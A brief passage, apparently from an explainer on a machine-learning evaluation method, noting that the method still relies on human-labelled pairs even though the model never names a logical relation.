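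The method doesn't eliminate the need for labels either. The model never has to name a logical relation, but without pairs that people had already labelled, the researchers couldn't have discovered that the test worked in reverse.
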